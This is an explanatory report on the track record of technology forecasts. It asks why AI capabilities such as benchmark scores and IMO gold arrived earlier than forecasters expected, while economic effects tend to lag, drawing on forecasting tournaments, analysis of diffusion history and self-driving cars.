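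The most popular alternative is Wright's law, in which costs fall with the total amount produced rather than with time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best. But according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), it only slightly outperforms a time trend. The two methods also usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little confidence to a forecast.

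### Experts compared with trends

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked experts' past forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies against the actual costs. They did the same with model forecasts made from data available at various earlier dates. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary with comments from the researchers, the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies.

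Both approaches were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies and social and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector. The six technologies probably benefited from many of the same changes, so they provide fewer than six independent tests of the approaches.

In 2015, researchers surveyed experts on the future cost of wind power. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) compares their answers with actual costs in 2019 and 2020, which were below even the experts' low estimates. The experts had given only a 10% chance of that happening. In a new survey in 2020, experts expected future costs to be about half what the 2015 survey had predicted. Extrapolating the historical trend might not have been much more accurate, because onshore costs had been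 falling two to four times as fast, relative to the amount built, as they had historically. Berkeley Lab says that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 proved wrong.

Forecasts of nuclear costs in the US erred in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that they were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Early and late errors can therefore balance out across all technologies, as they did in the study of dated forecasts, even when forecasts within a single field have large and lasting errors.

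The ranges were as much of a problem as the central estimates. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write that experts are often seriously overconfident and that true values fall outside their ranges too often. It may help to ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customizing. Researchers convert these ratings into a rate of cost decline, based on how similar technologies have developed. For three energy technologies, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Wide ranges overlap more easily, so that figure alone doesn't show the forecasts were precise.

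### The trouble with scoring old forecasts

Open Philanthropy studied how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that the historical record provides little useful evidence. One reason is that some of the forecasts are vague. In 1964, one forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Whether that came true depends on whether beating people at chess is enough or the machine must also do other things well. Another forecast from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The internet had thousands of users long before it had billions, so whether this forecast was right depends on how many users count as wide access.

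Few old forecasts came with probabilities, which makes their hit rates hard to judge. Getting half right is a good result for a forecaster who gave each prediction a 50% chance, but a terrible one for a forecaster who gave each 90%. Hit rates also depend on how hard the questions were, because a forecaster can reach almost any rate by adding safe predictions, such as that the world's population will grow. Comparing the forecasts with a simple trend or a poll from the same time would expose this, but such comparisons are seldom available.

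Kott and Perconti cite a study of mental health care that shows how a baseline helps in judging accuracy. In 1981 its forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur by 2011 and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of skill. It would be weaker evidence if some of the answers were obvious in 1981.

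Forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, since most of these exercises had no plan to check the results. When one method does better than another in a collection of old forecasts, the people who used it may have chosen easier questions. Only an experiment that assigns methods or training at random can rule this out.

LEAP avoids many of these faults through its settlement rules and accuracy prizes. Its forecasts for 2030 should give much better evidence than any study of old predictions, but readers will have to act on them before their accuracy is known.

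### What carries over to AI

The most widely supported finding is that forecasts about computing are more accurate than most. Albright found this in predictions from 1967, Kott and Perconti in predictions from the 1990s, and Fye and colleagues in a separate sample. Albright attributes it to steady gains in capability and falling costs, which were already visible in 1967. AI shows similar trends, such as growth in the length of tasks it can complete, as measured by METR. This is some reason to trust forecasts of AI capability more than forecasts of new weapons or medicines.

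Kott and Perconti's study is a much weaker reason to trust forecasts of AI's adoption and effects than forecasts of its capabilities. They deliberately scored whether a technology was ready, because its use would also depend on markets or on whether a war broke out. The forecasts they scored resemble a forecast that AI will be able to do most accounting work by 2031, not one that most firms will use it for accounting by then. Historically, adoption has often lagged far behind readiness.

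The record of past forecasts that gave dates is also a rough check on how uncertain AI forecasters should be. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder matches a lognormal curve with a spread of about 0.85, wider than the 0.6 implied by the older forecasts. His range was therefore not unusually narrow by that standard, but this comparison doesn't test whether his median was right.

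Farmer and Lafond's formula shows why AI trends are harder to extrapolate than solar panel prices. METR's series starts in 2019, so a five-year forecast covers almost as many years as the data. A forecaster who uses only the faster trend since 2023 has little more than three years of data, and uncertainty about the trend then matters more than future shocks. Testing more models from the same years would not reduce that uncertainty, because the estimated rate of a random walk depends only on the first and last values.

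AI is also improving faster than any of the 53 technologies in the sample. The cost of DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, fell by about 57% a year, halving roughly every ten months. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and later estimates are faster. In the sample, technologies that improved faster had larger random shocks. If AI follows that pattern, an error range based on a slower technology would be too narrow for it, although task length may not behave like a cost.

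Forecasts work best when the unit stays fixed, as a kilowatt-hour of electricity did between 1990 and 2020 and a television did not. Farmer and Lafond think better units would have improved their results. AI measures are closer to the television. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. The choice of trend model can matter as much as the data. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that reasonable models can give materially different cost projections even with the same assumed learning rate.

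A forecaster cannot tell from any of these studies whether predicted dates for AI milestones are likely to be too early or too late. Forecasts for a whole field can err in one direction for years, as they did for wind and nuclear power, so the best evidence of bias in AI forecasts comes from AI questions whose outcomes are now known, such as those in a 2022 forecasting tournament on AI and other risks.

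## Why AI capabilities have often arrived earlier than forecast

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed its four stages to reward accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

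By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about language models' scores on the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (which tests reading of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025.

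| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in language models would make all four of these outcomes more likely, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500.

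Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

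Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have failed badly on the AI tests, where scores rose a great deal, so the rule's good average results are no reason to use it for AI.

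The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt found similar errors in forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters in these contests underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports that forecasts were too low, but it says experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did.

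### Forecasts made since 2024

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of such surprises. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
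| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high, and the forecasts for two test scores were too low. But half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the tournament's participants. Their largest error was about revenue, which most people would not count as a capability. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

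AI has already overtaken some forecasts by LEAP's more cautious experts. In 2025, when the score on the FrontierMath test was 19%, the panel's median forecast for 2030 was 75%. According to Murphy and colleagues, the question covers Tiers 1–3 of the test, which leave out the hardest problems. The score had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, so 39% of the forecast rise had happened with five years left. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated that a model with 169 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, would score about 80% to 85% on those tiers. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. If Cotra's conversion holds, AI may have passed the panel's 2030 median four years early, but this is inferred from an index, not measured on the test. Epoch AI also corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so newer scores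 are not quite comparable with the one the experts saw.

A forecast about programming looked too low even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports LEAP's forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

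A forecaster commented that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The median expert's 2030 forecast was almost certainly too low as an answer to the question, because a later, lower score can't undo the record. It is much less clear how far AI programming had advanced beyond what the experts expected.

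Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP panelists forecast the longest task length at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed the public's end-of-year forecast and was within 20 minutes of the experts'.

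### Cotra's ten predictions

Most of these forecasts concern scores, but Cotra, who came third in the survey of 421 people, also predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, giving the easier ones about an 80% chance and the harder ones about 20%. In August, her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), scored the predictions as of the 13th.

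| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of a new strategy game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
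| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra had the impression that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, which would mean nine to ten and a half months of expected progress in the seven months since January. Her odds implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if successes came evenly through the year. By a generous count, AI had managed four by mid-August. That is a third more than expected, which fits her impression, but without the mathematics paper AI would have been on schedule.

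The prediction that AI would write a paper is the most doubtful entry. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked, but several people told Cotra that AI couldn't explain such research well enough to write the paper on its own. She also relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and Sol, to score the list, and they sometimes disagreed. For example, Fable rated it likely that AI had organized a child's party somewhere without anyone reporting it, while Sol rated it unlikely.

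In December 2024, she had overestimated AI's 2025 scores on every test in the survey except FrontierMath, according to Planned Obsolescence. She also predicted annualized revenue of about $17 billion, a little over half of the true figure. So a skilled forecaster overestimated AI's test scores one year and underestimated its abilities the next.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some well-known forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions for 2025 in their *AI 2027* scenario and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Averages across categories of prediction were between 58% and 66%, while averages across the 15 individual predictions were 75% or 84%. Seven of those 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the graders didn't want it to dominate the result.

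Individual scores varied widely. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual result was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. METR task length was growing at 104% of the pace of one path from the forecasters' model, but at 66% of the pace on the chart they had published, which contained an error. AI's speed-up of research was well behind the scenario. One of the graders explains in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this low score comes mostly from a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, not from slower growth since then.

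In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the improvement may come from a change in method, since the group had dropped the mid-2025 test predictions, including the one for SWE-bench. It also acknowledged that the scenario's mid-2026 section, in which China merges its AI projects into one national effort, had so far been wrong. The scenario was faster than the group's own median forecasts, so progress at 75% of its pace was not necessarily behind those forecasts.

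On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing nearly all of it within a year (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant, and many later reports left out the "may".

If he meant all code everywhere, his six-month forecast was far too high. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the forecast. It gave an F, estimating that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that went into real products. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but nobody has produced an industry-wide figure near 90%.

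Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Greenblatt, examines the more generous reading, that Amodei's forecast was about Anthropic. Seven months after the forecast, Greenblatt believed that AI wrote about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company's total might have been closer to 90% if it included single-use scripts. Amodei said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams".

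Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic would need nine to 15 months in all. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of its merged code in May, 14 months after the forecast, up from low single digits before February 2025. That growth was very fast, but slower than Amodei had forecast. Greenblatt reads the original statement as giving the forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. If that reading is right, Amodei allowed roughly a one-in-three chance of a miss, so the miss is only mild evidence against his judgement. When John Gruber returned to the forecast after a year in *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on his blog Daring Fireball, he expected to laugh at it but concluded that Amodei had mainly oversimplified.

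### Old baselines and old growth rates

A popular explanation for early arrivals is anchoring, in which forecasters start from the current value and adjust too little. LEAP's forecast of METR task length fits this explanation well. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to the forecast 3.4 hours at the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's original estimate, but later estimates showed much faster growth. Cotra's January forecast implied a doubling about every five months at 50% success, and by early March she thought that was too slow as well.

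The revenue forecast shows how much an outdated starting value can matter. The survey gave revenue of $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The final result was 1.9 times the median forecast. An error of that size splits neatly into two factors:

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

About half of the error came from the forecast's outdated baseline. The other half came from underestimated growth, since revenue grew 4.75-fold from the true baseline, while the forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the old one.

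Respondents who guessed too low on Cybench often reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from an old score of 55%, although a new model had just reached 72%. The median forecast was still too high, so anchoring on old scores doesn't explain every result.

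### Computing power, money and better algorithms

Forecasters could also have underestimated how much companies would spend on AI, but the best evidence, from an older forecasting model, suggests that the larger error was about algorithms, the methods that let developers get the same result from less computing power. Few people in 2022 foresaw data centres on the present scale. Yet the blogger Scott Alexander's review of models by Cotra and Tom Davidson, quoted in a reader's comment on a LessWrong copy of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, finds that they were close on company spending and on how much computing power each dollar would buy. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true rate at 200%.

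Growth of 30% a year multiplies the value of a given amount of computing power by 3.7 over five years, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Mistaking one rate for the other would therefore distort a forecast more than a tenfold error in spending. Her estimate of the rate came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Later research found that measured progress is about ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and AlexNet's task had become easy.

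The *AI 2027* grading is also evidence against computing power being the main source of forecasting error. Growth in computing power was roughly on schedule in 2025, while most other measures were not. The grading's best guess, though a very uncertain one, was that no company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, the gains in test scores during the rest of that year came from other sources, including better training methods.

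### New methods and steep curves

A new method can suddenly make past trends a poor guide to future progress. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, about a week after Cotra had registered her forecasts for 2025. Models like o3 learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. o3 raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72%. Participants in the 2022 tournament could not have known about o3, but a well-calibrated forecaster looking three years ahead should allow for methods that don't exist yet.

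The way test scores rise makes such jumps look even larger. Even if an AI's underlying ability rises steadily, its score may follow a logistic curve, as adoption often does, and stay near zero for years before it climbs. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and that many people therefore expected slow progress.

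A score of 0% gives very little information about the trend. If GPT-3's true success rate was 1%, a logistic curve through 5% in 2024 would reach 50% about seven years later. If it was 0.1%, the curve would reach 50% in about three years. A small test can't distinguish between these rates, so a score of 0% didn't justify confident forecasts of slow progress.

The curve explains only part of what followed, though. Even the faster path reaches only about 30% in mid-2026, but by that July the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified scores above 97%. Progress in the underlying ability must have sped up, probably because of new methods.

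People who know about S-shaped curves can also overcorrect. Several respondents in the 2025 survey argued that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of its curve and would soon reach about 90%, but the score stopped at 81%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the cause. In February 2026, however, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems are about 16% of the whole set, enough to hold scores down in 2025. Forecasters who extrapolate a score to 90% are also assuming that at least that share of the problems is graded correctly.

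### Milestones that are easy to check

Cotra suggests another reason why some capabilities on her list arrived early. She chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Developers can train a model on problems with a clear test of success, and an AI agent can check its own work and try again. Her results fit this explanation, since progress in mathematics, where software can check a proof, was well ahead of her predictions, while the wedding, where success depends on judgement and months of dealing with people, was still far off.

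Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the length of software task AI can complete half the time is around 20 times greater for easily checked tasks than for METR's. The author had expected a factor of four. That fivefold error is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress if task length doubles every four months. For tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the paper estimates a length two or three times shorter than for METR's. The same model could therefore complete easily checked tasks 40 to 60 times longer than the randomly picked tasks it can complete.

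Fast progress on exact tests explains early arrivals only if forecasters didn't allow for it. Everyone in the 2022 tournament knew that the questions were about exact tests, and could have reasoned that AI improves quickly on them. The Redwood estimate is good evidence that even a specialist who expected this effect underestimated it. Ease of measurement is not enough by itself, since the price of hydrogen is also easy to measure and fell more slowly than expected. Faster progress than forecast seems to depend on whether AI developers can practise against the measure cheaply, thousands of times.

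Of these explanations, outdated growth rates and the advantage of easily checked tasks have the best support. New methods explain some of the largest jumps, and S-shaped curves explain why those jumps surprised people who had watched scores stay flat. The idea that forecasters underestimated spending has the weakest support, although the tournament's published results don't show what participants assumed about spending.

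### From a passed test to a changed outcome

Tasks in a test like RE-Bench have clear goals and quick feedback, and few require parallel work. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and long periods in which nobody knows whether an idea is working. Epoch AI therefore warns that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't imply that AI can automate research, even though METR built the test to track progress toward that. To take an everyday example, Cotra thinks AI may already have every skill it needs to plan a child's birthday party, yet she hadn't seen it happen, and setting up the system might take more effort and money than the party is worth.

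The forecast about code raises the same problem at work. Suppose that programmers spend half their time writing code and AI does 90% of that writing instantly. Their work would still take 55% of the original time, so they would be 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double if AI wrote 90% of their code. A reader replied that anything below a fourfold gain would be surprising, because engineers remain responsible for the quality of the code they merge. In this simple model, a fourfold gain would be possible only if engineers had spent 83% of their time writing code.

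The extra code may also be worth less. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) lists reasons why more code need not mean proportionally more research. AI code may be longer than human code that does the same job, and researchers may write some of it because they enjoy it. AI may also speed up low-stakes coding more than twentyfold, producing code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Twenty times as much code would be worth the same as the original amount at 5% and four times as much at 20%, and counting the lines that AI wrote can't show which is closer to the truth.

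## Why effects arrive later than capabilities

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy has to allow for at least two waits, first for the capability to arrive and then for its adoption. Suppose each wait is equally likely to last one, three or six years, independently of the other. Each then has a two-thirds chance of lasting less than five years. The table gives the total wait, in years, for the nine equally likely combinations.

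| | Adoption takes 1 year | Adoption takes 3 years | Adoption takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability takes 1 year | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Capability takes 3 years | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Capability takes 6 years | 7 | 9 | 12 |

Three of the nine totals are under five years, so the chance that both stages finish in time is one in three. The chance that neither stage takes six years is higher, at 44% (2/3 × 2/3), but it includes the case of two three-year stages, which take six years in sequence. A forecaster who uses the 44% figure assumes that the stages run at the same time. In practice, stages often overlap a little because firms can prepare for a capability before it arrives, which would put the chance between 33% and 44%. Adding a third stage with the same odds, for the time between adoption and a visible effect, would cut the one-in-three chance to 15%.

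The lengths of the two stages may also be correlated. The next table compares independent stages with two extreme cases. In one, both stages always take the same time. In the other, a one-year stage is always paired with a six-year stage, and a three-year stage with another three-year stage.

| Both stages finish within | Independent | Same length | Short with long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11% | 33% | 0% |
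| 5 years | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 years | 89% | 67% | 100% |

When the stages have the same length, very short and very long totals both become more common. The variance of the total shows why:

Var(capability + adoption) = Var(capability) + Var(adoption) + 2 Cov(capability, adoption)

A positive covariance widens the spread of the totals, and a negative one narrows it. The five-year chance stays at 33% in the second column only because of the numbers chosen here. If one-year stages were always paired with three-year stages, and six-year stages with each other, the correlation would still be positive but the chance would be 67%.

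The time a capability takes to arrive could be positively or negatively correlated with the time it then takes to spread. Abundant money speeds up both stages, and a more capable system is often easier to use. But firms and regulators may be unprepared for a capability that arrives early, whereas useful software and rules may already be in place for one that arrives late. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues seem to expect a positive correlation. Their median forecast for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 is 8% if AI progress is slow, 12.9% if moderate and 24.2% if rapid.

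### Old factories and new motors

Electricity is the best-known example of a long wait between a working technology and its effects. Edison and Swan introduced their light bulbs in 1879, and Edison's generating stations in New York and London date from 1881. According to the economic historian David (1990), electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. On a smooth S-shaped curve through those two points, the share would have been only about 10% in 1905, so even a correct five-year forecast made in 1900 could have given little hint of the later growth.

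*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article, quotes David's explanation that the delay occurred because factory owners could not profitably replace plants that still worked. In an invented example, a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run, an electric one costs $80,000, and building either costs the equivalent of $30,000 a year. Someone building a new factory will choose electricity, at a total of $110,000 a year instead of $130,000. An owner who already has a steam factory will keep it, because the money for building it is already spent and running it costs only $100,000 a year. If factories last 25 years and wear out at an even rate, electricity will reach only a fifth of them in five years, even though every owner knows it is better.

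Owners who did switch often gained little at first. Many replaced steam with electric power but kept the old layout, in which one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. In the 1920s, factories began to give each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930. Electric drive saved energy, but Devine considers it more important that factories could produce more with the same capital and labour. To get that gain, they had to change their machinery and the way they organised work.

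Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked on the contrast between rapid investment in information technology and slow productivity growth in the statistics. In 1990 David pointed out that the microprocessor, which he dates to 1970, was about as old as Edison's light bulb had been in 1900. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that during the boom of the late 1990s, information technology added about 0.65 percentage points to the annual growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. That boom came more than 25 years after the microprocessor, which is a shorter wait than electricity's 40 years but much longer than the five years these forecasts cover.

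These cases are famous partly because the delay was so long. Smartphones, which people could adopt without building new factories, saturated their market within about ten years.

Economists have also measured these delays across many technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used two centuries of data from 166 countries to estimate that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, gives an average of 41 years for 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and sustainable energy.

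Both averages measure the adoption lag, which in this research is the time until a technology first arrives in a country, so they don't show how long AI will take to change the American economy. They also include poor countries, which many inventions reached very late. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the adoption lag from the intensity of adoption, which is how much people use a technology once it arrives. A chatbot arrives in a country as soon as someone there can open its website, so AI's adoption lag may be close to zero in much of the world while its intensity is still low. Intensity can stay low for a long time. The working paper finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

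Both estimates of the lag come with evidence that newer technologies have arrived faster than older ones. This is good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but it gives little idea of how much faster.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most influential case for slow effects based on this history. It divides progress into the invention of new AI methods, innovation (turning methods into products), adoption by individuals and firms, and diffusion, in which use spreads and organisations, norms and sometimes laws change to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They use "normal" to include technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet.

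The argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up essay, complains that many people came round to its view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. It argues that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough tomorrow would be evidence for or against the view, because most of the limits it describes lie outside the AI system. One of its examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the harm from not modernising it. Better software would not fix that, because the obstacle is institutional.

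They also argue that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that were not holding it back. Earlier technology has already made many of the easy improvements, and regulation is often why the remaining slow steps are slow. In law and some kinds of research, competitors may use AI mainly to outdo each other. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, their measured productivity rises but neither client is better off.

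Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test with news about capabilities, because no breakthrough would count against it. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think people's choices will shape it, and they call their view a prescription as much as a prediction. However, if firms reorganised whole industries around AI within a few years of getting it, that would be strong evidence against their claim that these changes take decades.

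The record of *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, supports their separation of stages. Narayanan and Kapoor judge its predictions about the technology to have been remarkably accurate, but its predictions about social effects to have mostly pointed in the wrong direction. They say Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them. This is only one scenario, but the same person made both sets of predictions with the same information, so differences in skill between forecasters can't explain the contrast.

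### Reliability, rules and self-driving cars

A tool that often fails can still save time if its mistakes do little harm. For example, a job might take a person 60 minutes, while an AI does it instantly with an 80% chance of success. If someone spends 20 minutes checking each result, catches 90% of the failures and redoes those jobs by hand, the average job takes about 31 minutes.

The checker still misses failures in 2% of jobs. If each missed failure takes 50 hours to fix, these failures add an hour to the average job, which makes the job slower with the AI than without it. If the AI's chance of success rises to 98%, the average time per job falls to about 27 minutes, including the time spent fixing missed failures. The same AI could therefore spread quickly in advertising but hardly at all in hospitals until its failure rate fell about tenfold. This helps explain Narayanan and Kapoor's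 finding that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical.

Rules and professional liability add to the delay in such fields, though overall figures for AI use can obscure it. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

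Self-driving cars show how long the last gains in reliability can take. In the mid-2010s, several carmakers and technology companies expected to have driverless cars on the road by about 2020. The robotaxi company Waymo now carries passengers without a driver, but only in certain cities. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, traces the development of Waymo's cars back 20 years. Karger and colleagues' description of moderate AI progress by 2030 includes robotaxis that can drive anywhere people can, about a decade after the companies expected to have driverless cars on the road.

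Part of the difficulty is that dangerous events are rare. In McKinsey's interview *The inflection point has arrived*, Waymo's Saswat Panigrahi mentions a car in Phoenix travelling 60 to 70 miles an hour over the speed limit, which he had not known anyone did. Waymo has driven billions of miles in simulation and makes most of its discoveries there, but its engineers have to learn that such drivers exist before they can simulate them.

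Proving that a car is safe also takes many miles of driving. Americans have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive. A driverless fleet that was exactly as dangerous would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of covering 300 million miles without a fatal crash. So a fleet needs about 300 million miles without one before anyone can be 95% confident that it is safer than people. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver at the time of the interview. By its own analysis of more than 70 million of those miles, its cars were 70% to 90% safer than human drivers, depending on the measure. That analysis needed far fewer miles because it used more frequent events, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

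Adoption adds a separate delay. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 100 million miles are about one part in 30,000 of that. Waymo can't raise that share with new software alone, because every additional mile needs a car to drive it.

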